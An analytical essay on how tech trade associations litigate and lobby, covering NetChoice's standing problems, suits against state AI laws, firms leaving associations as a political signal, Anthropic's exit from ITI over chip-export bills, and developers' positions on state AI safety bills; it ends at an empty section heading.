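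Under the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a court hearing a First Amendment facial challenge must first work out what the law covers, then decide which applications of it are unconstitutional. The court can strike down the law only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The associations had argued mostly about feeds like Facebook's, but the laws might also have covered private messages, online marketplaces and payment apps.

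Suppose a law covers ten kinds of online service and violates the rights of the companies that run three of them. Each of those companies could win a case about its own service, but a facial challenge, which targets the whole law, would probably fail. (Real cases are less clear-cut, because judges weigh a law's applications rather than count them.) Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Unanimously Returns NetChoice Cases to Lower Courts* quotes the Court's statement that NetChoice's choice of facial challenges "comes at a cost".

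NetChoice calls the decision a victory, and it has a point, because the majority treated choosing and arranging posts as a form of expression. But the majority left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed based only on users' online behavior.

Both facial and as-applied challenges are difficult for associations. A facial challenge requires evidence about every service a law covers, including those of nonmembers. An as-applied challenge requires evidence about the members' own services, and the more a case depends on that evidence, the harder it is to meet the third requirement in *Hunt*.

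### Losing on personalized feeds

NetChoice has dozens of members, but in its challenge to California's SB 976 it identified only six platforms that it thought the law covered, and it supplied statements about how three of them worked: YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Judge Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that an algorithm carrying out human editors' choices is likely to count as expression, while one that gives users what they seem to want probably doesn't. Members' algorithms differ, so the trial judge could reasonably require the members to take part in the case. The facial challenge to the feed restriction failed too. In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), NetChoice asked the court to reconsider both rulings, but the court refused.

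In November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok each sued California in their own names, which solved the standing problem, and explained how their feeds worked. The cases went to the same trial judge, Edward Davila, who had already doubted that such feeds were expressive. He denied the companies a preliminary injunction, calling their message to users "merely a mirror" of the users' own interests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Later in August he also refused to block the law during their appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

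Other judges have gone further in criticizing these suits. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether the Constitution allows associational standing at all. He objected that an association with one injured member can seek relief for all its members, including those the law hasn't harmed. In March 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel observed that NetChoice had been in many such cases and was "presumably aware of the expectations for a facial challenge", according to *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed NetChoice in court.

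The doctrine can help small companies, though. Google can afford its own case, but Dreamwidth, a small blogging site that NetChoice also described to the court in California, would find it much harder to bring one.

### What a member gains and gives up

Companies that sue through an association can share the cost. Meta, TikTok and Google hired three different law firms to make many of the same arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025). NetChoice had used one main firm, Lehotsky Keller Cohn, for all its members. An association that sues often can also build on its earlier cases. When NetChoice (2026) challenged Minnesota's warning labels for social media, it cited the order it had won against similar labels in Colorado.

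Suing through an association also keeps a member's name out of the case title. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Nebraska law on minors' use of social media, lists NetChoice as the only plaintiff. When the companies sued California themselves, they were in the headline, and the attorney general's office accused them of targeting children "solely to increase their profits". But suing through an association offers limited anonymity, since the Ninth Circuit's opinion in NetChoice's own case names Google, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest and X as members.

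When an association wins an as-applied challenge, its members can get a benefit that outsiders don't. TikTok doesn't belong to NetChoice, so a state could still enforce its law against TikTok if a court order protected only NetChoice's members. A court victory is often a collective good in Olson's sense, but an order like this gives companies a selective incentive to join.

A company that sues through an association gives up control of the case. The association decides whether to challenge the whole law or only its effect on members, and a company that preferred a narrow case is still affected by any bad precedent. The association may also need members to explain their products to the court. De Figueiredo and Tiller found that large companies tended to avoid associations when lobbying meant sharing secrets with them, and the same worry probably applies to a lawsuit about how an algorithm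 works.

### Wins and losses since 2025

In a review of its year in court, NetChoice (2025) counted ten new cases and four permanent injunctions, which are final orders blocking a law. The table sorts 15 state laws on social media, app stores and children's online safety by the latest reported ruling in a challenge by NetChoice or CCIA. It doesn't include every case, and appeals may have changed some of the older results.

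| Status after the ruling | State and date of ruling |
|---|---|
| Blocked, at least in its central part (8 laws) | Arkansas (three laws: March 2025, December 2025, April 2026), Colorado (2025), Georgia (2025), Louisiana (December 2025), Virginia (February 2026), Texas content rules (2026) |
| Main provisions enforceable (4 laws) | Mississippi (August 2025), California SB 976 (September 2025), Florida (2025), Texas app stores (July 2026) |
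| Mixed or unsettled (3 laws) | California design code (March 2026), Ohio (June 2026), Tennessee (August 2026) |

NetChoice has done better before trial judges than on appeal, although an appeals court upheld the order against the Texas content rules. Only two of the eight blocked laws, in Arkansas and Louisiana, are under permanent injunctions. Most of the other orders are preliminary, including the one in Virginia (Bissell, 2026, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*) and the April order against Arkansas's second attempt at age verification (Law360, *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*).

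Rulings by appeals courts or the Supreme Court made all four laws in the second row enforceable. After the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law, Bluesky and Nextdoor said they would block visitors from the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, so NetChoice may still win that case. The Court also rejected CCIA's request to keep Texas's app-store law on hold and gave no explanation, according to NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026).

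Lawsuits over design codes, which regulate how websites treat children, have had the most complicated results. NetChoice won an order blocking California's code, the country's first, but the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that order because the evidence didn't show that the age-estimation rule was unconstitutional on its face (Bloomberg Law, *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). In November, NetChoice sued over Vermont's code, which takes effect at the start of 2027, arguing that the law doesn't define the "proportionate age assurance" it requires (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026).

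Ohio's parental-consent law was among the laws NetChoice had permanently blocked. An appeals court ruled for the state in June 2026 but put its decision on hold while NetChoice goes to the Supreme Court. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports on NetChoice's planned petition. The same court revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). That decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

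### Suits against state AI laws

Associations have been less visible in challenges to AI laws. In 2025 the National Retail Federation sued New York over a law that makes stores tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge dismissed the case that October. The law covers simple pricing software as well as AI, so the case is a borderline example of a challenge to an AI law.

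In October 2026, NetChoice's *Litigation Center* featured no challenge to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or a law on chatbots. The page shows only a selection of cases, so NetChoice may have filed one that isn't listed, and other associations could have sued. NetChoice's two November suits against New York concern other laws. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that one challenges warning labels, and *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the other challenges the state's SAFE for Kids Act. A challenge to the RAISE Act could still come, because NetChoice often sues shortly before a law takes effect, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as SB 976's age checks.

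Elon Musk's xAI sued in its own name in the best-known challenge to a state AI law. The suit, filed in December 2025, challenges California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law compels speech. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest but thinks the suit is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments.

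An association would struggle to bring the trade-secrets claim because a court would need to know what is in xAI's datasets and how carefully the company guards them. The need for such individual evidence can defeat associational standing. xAI accepted the publicity of suing alone, but it didn't give the court enough of this evidence and in effect argued as an association might. In March 2026 the judge refused to block the law, faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

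The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). In April, xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with AB 2013, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law. The two companies may think the law's demands are reasonable. But a developer that disliked the law could also comply for now and let xAI pay for the lawsuit and take the criticism, since a favourable precedent would help every developer. This would be free-riding in Olson's sense, and it doesn't require an association.

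A company can also sue in its own name and have an association file a supporting brief. NetChoice filed such briefs for X and the video site Rumble in their challenge to a California law on deceptive election content, and for Anthropic in its dispute with music publishers.

### When a member supports the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and belongs to TechNet, which sues governments. In 2025 TechNet and NetChoice went to court to challenge a federal agency's attempt to supervise digital payments. If TechNet sued over SB 53, Anthropic would probably help fund the case even if it objected, because dues normally go into a common budget. TechNet could ask only willing members to pay the lawyers, but everyone's dues would still support the staff who managed the case.

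Anthropic could probably stay off the list of injured members. An association generally has to identify at least one member that the law harms, and in California, NetChoice named only a few of its dozens of members. But SB 53 applies to a small number of large developers, so if TechNet named only two or three, people would notice who was missing. California's lawyers would also have good reason to mention Anthropic. It has said that the law formalizes what it and many other developers already do, which would weaken a claim that the law is a heavy burden.

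A member's disagreement may even threaten an association's standing to sue. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit let a contractors' association challenge a policy that benefited some of its own members, but the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and neighbouring states, treated a similar conflict as a reason to deny standing. A suit over SB 53 would most likely go to a court in California, where the Ninth Circuit's more permissive rule applies. Anthropic could still file a brief supporting the state. If it stayed silent and TechNet won an order covering all its members, Anthropic would no longer be bound by a law it had publicly supported and would have to decide whether to keep following it voluntarily.

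## Leaving an association as a political signal

A company that objects to its association's lobbying can resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Unhappy customers mostly leave and unhappy citizens mostly complain, but a member of a trade association can easily do either.

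A member that leaves an association loses its say in the association's position. Hirschman worried that the people who cared most about an organization's quality would leave first, making reform less likely. In the earlier example of a safety bill, the five members' preferred levels of strictness averaged 56. If the member at 90 resigns, the average falls to 47.5, so the association's position moves further from what that member wanted.

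Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from a public good. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people the public schools educated. Likewise, a company that leaves its association must still obey any law the association helps pass, so it has a reason to keep caring about the association's lobbying and to resign as publicly as possible.

### When leaving is believable

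Any company can say that it disagrees with its association, because it gives up almost nothing by saying so. Leaving can be a costly signal, an act that shows a firm's real preference because a firm without that preference would not find the sacrifice worthwhile.

Suppose membership is worth 3 to a firm after dues, and being believed when it says it disagrees with the association is worth 2, in goodwill from customers, employees or legislators. One firm wants the association's lobbying to fail and values weakening that lobbying at 2. Another firm only wants the credit for disagreeing.

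| | Wants the lobbying to fail | Only wants the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from weaker lobbying | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain from leaving | 4 | 2 |
| Value of the lost membership | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

An outsider who sees a firm leave can infer that it wanted the lobbying to fail, but only if membership is worth between 2 and 4. If membership were worth 1, a firm that only wanted credit for leaving would also leave if it expected people to believe it, so people would have little reason to believe it. If membership were worth 5, neither kind of firm would leave, and outsiders would learn nothing from seeing a firm stay.

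The signal also fails if the firm can replace what it gives up. If a second association provides two-thirds of the same benefits, the firm loses only the remaining third by leaving the first. If the second association lobbies for the same policy, the firm is still paying for the lobbying it says it opposes. To judge a departure, we need to know which other associations the firm kept paying.

Even a believable departure doesn't reveal a company's motive. The firm in the example might want the lobbying to fail because it cares about the public or because it expects to make money.

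### The Chamber of Commerce in 2009

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and a Chamber official called for a public hearing on climate science that he compared to the Scopes trial, the 1925 case over the teaching of evolution. That autumn Apple and the electricity companies PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon left the Chamber. Nike resigned from the board but remained a member to argue for climate legislation from inside.

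The companies that left gave up their place in the country's largest business lobby. This was probably a modest loss for the three electricity companies, because they stayed in the Edison Electric Institute, which specializes in their industry. They also belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups that lobbied for a cap on emissions. Exelon, the country's largest operator of nuclear plants, also had a commercial reason to want a cap. Putting a price on carbon makes electricity from coal and gas more expensive, which lets a nuclear operator charge more without paying for emissions.

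The Chamber did not change its position after the departures. In early 2010 it went to court to challenge the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the climate bill failed in the Senate that year. The Chamber did not endorse a "market-based approach" to cutting emissions until January 2021, as a president committed to climate policy took office. The departures are unlikely to explain that shift, since they had happened more than 11 years earlier.

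### ALEC in 2012 and 2014

Companies left ALEC, the supplier of model bills, in two waves. The first came in 2012, after the killing of the teenager Trayvon Martin drew attention to ALEC's support for "stand your ground" laws, which expand the right to use deadly force in self-defence. Coca-Cola, Kraft, McDonald's and other consumer companies left while activists threatened boycotts. Within weeks, ALEC closed the task force that handled guns and voting rules. Internal documents published by the Guardian in 2013 showed that ALEC had lost about 60 corporate members over two years and hoped to win back about 40 of them.

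ALEC did change, but many companies had left at once, and few of the remaining companies had joined for its gun policy. ALEC gave up little by closing one task force to keep them.

Google left ALEC in September 2014 over climate change. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in a radio interview that joining had been a mistake and that people who denied climate change were "literally lying". Facebook and Yahoo left soon afterwards. Google gave up a convenient route to state legislators, but it stayed in the US Chamber, which was still fighting climate regulation. It also stayed in NetChoice, which took part in ALEC's technology task force and could still represent some of Google's interests there.

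Campaigners had been urging Google to leave ALEC, so it could expect praise for doing so. Google got that credit and kept substitutes for much of what it gave up, though this doesn't mean Schmidt was insincere. ALEC replied that its critics had confused free-market policy with climate denial, and it continued to oppose renewable-energy mandates and the Clean Power Plan.

### TotalEnergies and the American Petroleum Institute

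In January 2021 the French oil company Total (now TotalEnergies) said it would not renew its membership of the American Petroleum Institute (API). Total objected that API supported weakening methane rules, opposed subsidies for electric vehicles, and supported candidates who opposed the Paris Agreement.

By leaving the American Petroleum Institute (API), Total gave up a say in the main American oil lobby and in the committees that write its widely used technical standards. Total could still buy the standards, and it had less to lose than Exxon or Chevron because it produced far less oil and gas in the United States. It remained a member of other industry bodies, including the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers.

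The American Petroleum Institute (API) endorsed a price on carbon two months after Total left. President Biden had just taken office and Democrats had won control of the Senate, so API had good reason to propose a policy it could accept before Congress wrote another. BP and Shell had also stayed in API and were pressing for change from inside. The timing therefore doesn't show that Total's departure caused the endorsement. API still fought a proposed fee on methane emissions later that year.

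Nobody seems to have systematically measured whether departures change associations' positions. A study could compare associations that lost members over a policy with similar ones that did not, but this is hard because membership lists are often secret and many companies leave without explaining why. Famous departures are a poor sample because reporters are more likely to notice when a household name resigns in protest. Of these cases, only the 2012 departures from ALEC were followed by a quick change that is hard to explain without them.

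### The three chip bills

Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 over exports of AI chips. For years both parties had wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China, but the Trump administration broke with that consensus (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In January the White House introduced rules for selling fairly advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, with a 25% fee for the exporter (Tom's Hardware, *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*). Members of Congress then advanced three bills to put limits into law so that an administration couldn't simply drop them.

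- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** limits chip sales to China and other countries of concern. In its January version, buyers that were not on an American blacklist could get chips such as Nvidia's H20 without a licence, but anything more powerful would need approval from both the Commerce Department and Congress.
- **The Chip Security Act** is aimed at smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or otherwise monitor their inventory.
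- **The MATCH Act** covers the machines that make chips. It would restrict sales and servicing by foreign manufacturers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give their governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line.

Negotiators later changed the terms. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would now ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

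The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The committee also advanced the MATCH Act. American Compass supports all three bills. Their sponsors then sought to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

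ITI had been arguing against the Chip Security Act since at least March. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI accepted that companies may have commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but warned that a government mandate would make foreign customers suspect American control over the technology and look for other suppliers. The concern is reasonable, since a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf might not want hardware that Washington requires to report its location. The act's supporters reply that existing controls are too easy to reverse and evade, and that advanced chips help China's military.

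### Anthropic and the "broad consensus"

On September 3, ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees to strip the three bills from the defence bill, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in global markets. Five days later, Curi reported that Anthropic, which supported all three, was ending its membership. ITI confirmed that the company was leaving because of the bills. This confirmation makes it less likely that Anthropic left for another reason, such as saving on dues, and later presented its departure as a matter of principle.

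ITI's spokesperson said opposing the bills was the "broad consensus position" of the membership and that members were "aligned". "Consensus" can't have meant unanimity, since Anthropic disagreed strongly enough to leave. A year earlier, in a letter on economic security, ITI (2025) had called itself "consensus-driven" and said the letter reflected its members' collective opinions rather than any one company's position. That could describe a vote, a long negotiation, or a draft that most members never answered.

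Nvidia had an obvious reason to support the letter, but Google and OpenAI, which are also members, could have supported it, disliked it, or not cared. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill that would have limited Nvidia's sales by making chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. They could have supported that bill and still opposed the 2026 bills, because a right to buy first helps cloud companies, while a limit on remote access affects them directly. But their support for the earlier bill is a reason to want more evidence than a spokesperson's word that members were aligned. Anthropic's departure also made that claim easier to defend, because Anthropic was the only member known to disagree.

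Anthropic has long argued that advanced chips would help an authoritarian government build dangerous AI, and it has publicly supported export controls for that reason. It also has a commercial interest in the controls, because its Chinese competitors would find it harder to train and run models without the best American chips. Anthropic buys or rents a great deal of computing power, so it could also benefit if fewer chips went abroad. American Compass notes that under the AI OVERWATCH Act, sales of other advanced chips to adversaries must not harm American supply or computing capacity.

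A company can sincerely believe in a policy that helps it, so these interests don't show that the security argument is a pretext. Anthropic would probably gain from the controls whichever motive mattered more, so its departure doesn't show which one did. The departure is evidence that Anthropic really wanted the bills to pass, but outsiders have to judge the security argument on its merits.

Anthropic probably lost something by leaving ITI, but not much. It gave up its place on ITI's policy committees and a possible ally in disputes like its lawsuit with the Department of War, in which ITI had signed a brief. But it was already spending nearly $2 million a quarter on its own federal lobbying, and it had also joined TechNet, which offers some of the same services. If TechNet opposed the chip bills too, Anthropic would still be helping to fund the position that led it to leave ITI.

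Anthropic also risked annoying Nvidia, which supplies some of its chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. That risk would make resigning a bigger sacrifice than ITI's dues suggest. But Anthropic's support for chip controls was already public, so Nvidia learned little from the resignation.

Anthropic left ITI over export controls, but a safety law would be a harder test. The chip bills mainly restrict companies that sell chips, chip-making machines or access to data centres, whereas a law that required frontier developers to test their models or delay a release would restrict Anthropic itself. Leaving ITI is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up to defend such a law.

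### What has happened to the bills since

The bills had made much of their progress before Anthropic left. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that all three would go into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders add to it. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills, while Curi reported that they had entered the Senate package after "White House technical assistance". Both reports could be true, since officials sometimes help improve the wording of bills they oppose.

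In September 2025 the chip industry's association, SIA, asked Congress to leave the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill, saying the act would indefinitely pause legitimate sales abroad (SIA, 2025). Nvidia also lobbied against the act, with the White House's support, and Congress left it out. ITI made a similar request in 2026 and seems to have failed.

The most obvious difference is the Nvidia scandal of November 2026, over reports that the company's most powerful chips had reached China in violation of export controls. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, urged legislators to use the scandal to close loopholes. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

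On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, indicated for the first time that he supported the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last legislator whose approval negotiators needed. The same day, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for nearly four hours. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands, but said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers weren't sending them there (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

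Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI OVERWATCH Act, accused Nvidia at the hearing of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill and now saying it supported it. If Huang has changed his position, his support is a much weaker signal than Anthropic's resignation. He gave up little by endorsing a bill that was likely to pass anyway, in front of senators who were threatening his company with further investigation.

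House Republicans then published the text of the defence bill, dated December 8. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China and Russia, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. It would also cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers for use in the United States. That would still allow a large trade, since China could buy two million of these chips if American customers bought four million.

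Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. If it becomes law, Anthropic will get much of what it wanted on chips, but leaving ITI probably had little to do with that. The House committee votes and the Senate package came before the departure, and Scott announced his support almost three months after it, during the Nvidia scandal.

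## What frontier AI developers say and what their associations lobby for

Unlike the chip bills, state safety bills bind AI developers directly. Frontier developers or their trade associations have taken positions on at least six of them since 2024.

### Six state bills

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most powerful models follow written safety plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to suggest a different approach. SB 53, a narrower bill based on their report, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the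 state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois considered two AI bills in 2026. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for large-scale harm caused by their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. It does not appear to have become law. SB 315 follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual outside audit starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

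The Massachusetts Senate went further that month. Its economic development bill would make large developers hire outside evaluators to examine their frontier models for catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The House version has no such requirement. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30, and the bill fails if they don't finish by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

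### Positions bill by bill

In the table, a dash means that no public position is known. The company or association may still have lobbied in private.

| Bill | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Cautiously favourable, no endorsement | Opposed | Opposed | – | Opposed | Chamber of Progress and NetChoice urged a veto |
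| California SB 53 (2025) | Supported | – | – | – | Asked California to align with federal rules | Chamber of Progress and BSA opposed; TechNet, CCIA and California Chamber of Commerce "oppose unless amended" |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Policy chief critical | – | – | – | – | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA and CCIA opposed |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Opposed | – | – | – | Supported | – |
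| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | – | – | – | Supported | NetChoice opposed; CCIA asked for a veto; TechNet objected to audits |
| Massachusetts Senate bill (2026) | Supported | Opposed | – | – | Opposed | – |

The associations' positions on SB 53 come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An association that registers as "oppose unless amended" is offering to drop its opposition if particular changes are made. The staff warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the previous week's amendments.

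### Open agreement and silence

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in their own names, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, which they called "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after amendments (R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*). Google and Meta are members of NetChoice, but they weren't using it to hide their view, since they also opposed the bill publicly.

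Microsoft has no known position on any of the six bills. It most clearly agreed with its associations publicly when it backed Senator Cruz's AI framework alongside TechNet and ITI.

Google and Meta were much quieter about SB 53 than they had been about SB 1047 a year earlier. Neither took a known public position while legislators were debating the bill, although Meta called it a step in the right direction after it passed. TechNet and CCIA, which have both had Google employees in their leadership, asked for changes during the debate. Google and Meta said nothing in their own names about the RAISE Act, but Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA and CCIA signed a letter in May 2025 against "a prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025).

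The Future of Life Institute says Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through" CCIA and two other groups, but membership in those groups isn't enough to show that. The institute also lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google, but not under Anthropic or OpenAI, although all three companies have joined TechNet. Applying the same method to Anthropic would count it as an opponent of SB 53, which it endorsed.

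Some associations tell legislators not to assume that they speak for their members. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, NetChoice's testimony against the bill, Bos (2026) included a footnote saying that NetChoice's views do not necessarily represent those of its members. The footnote may well be accurate, and Google and Meta can also point to it if anyone asks them about the testimony.

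### Supporting safety but not the bill

A company can support safety rules in general while its association fights a particular one. OpenAI was in roughly this position on SB 53. In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it asked California to align its rules with federal and global safety guidelines instead of adding its own. The trade association TechNet asked for specific changes to the bill.

OpenAI's own position on SB 53 is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute records no public stance from OpenAI, but some critics read the letter as opposition, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI supported the bill once it was fairly clear that it would pass. If the critics are right, OpenAI and TechNet mostly agreed, but OpenAI put its objection more gently.

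The details of TechNet's objections help explain how a company could sincerely hold both views. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote a joint letter saying that they shared the goal of safe AI development. They then asked for several changes, including:

- at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty
- more flexibility on incident reports, since a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days
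- a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified
- stronger protection for trade secrets and for the risk summaries that developers must send to the state

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that publishes a framework voluntarily might still object to a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. Critics would answer that a framework with no penalty is only a statement of intent. SB 53's enforcement is fairly mild, though, because a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

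### Contradicting the association

KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. Its support put it publicly at odds with TechNet, which opposed the bill.

OpenAI also contradicted TechNet in Illinois, where it and Anthropic testified for SB 315. The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that the bill's audits would require "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. By then, legislators had amended the bill to specify who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, partly at Anthropic's request.

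OpenAI's testimony is more surprising than Anthropic's because in 2024 it opposed SB 1047 partly over its requirements for third-party evaluations and incident reporting, and SB 315 requires both incident reports and outside audits. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models became more capable. Illinois's bill also requires less than SB 1047 did, since auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures. A more critical reading is that OpenAI accepted a modest law to head off stricter ones, and it did cite Illinois as the better model when it opposed the Massachusetts bill a few months later.

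TechNet's objection did not stop the bill, and other associations kept fighting it. Bos told a House committee that the state was requiring companies to hire auditors who don't exist to apply standards that nobody has written. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made the same argument to Pritzker ten days later and suggested that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia had decided to do. The argument has some merit, because a poor audit could reassure the public without making anyone safer. But an audit requirement that starts in 2028 gives firms a reason to develop the missing skills and standards.

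NetChoice and CCIA used almost the same sentence to say that there was "no credible or standardized ecosystem" for such audits. A company with ties to both associations, such as Google, could have supplied the wording. It's at least as likely that one association's staff adapted the other's text, as associations often do.

### Where Anthropic withheld support or objected

Anthropic hasn't supported every safety bill. Its first position on SB 1047 was "support if amended." After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described the letter as support, but the letter did not endorse the bill. A year later, Anthropic criticized the bill's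 "prescriptive technical mandates."

Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, also criticized the RAISE Act in 2025 while it was still a bill. Anthropic objected to SB 3444 for a different reason. It thought the bill asked too little of developers. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

The criticism that Anthropic only supports laws that require little of it is a reasonable reading of its conduct in 2024 and 2025. It fits the company's support for the Massachusetts bill less well, because the bill would require outside evaluations every 120 days, which no American state has yet done. The Massachusetts Senate's version, *Senate No. 3224*, would also require an evaluation within 30 days of a developer publishing each risk report. Anthropic has called the proposal the clearest and strongest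 AI legislation in the country and paid for a poll on the subject, which was released as the Senate prepared to debate the bill.

### Do the laws burden smaller rivals?

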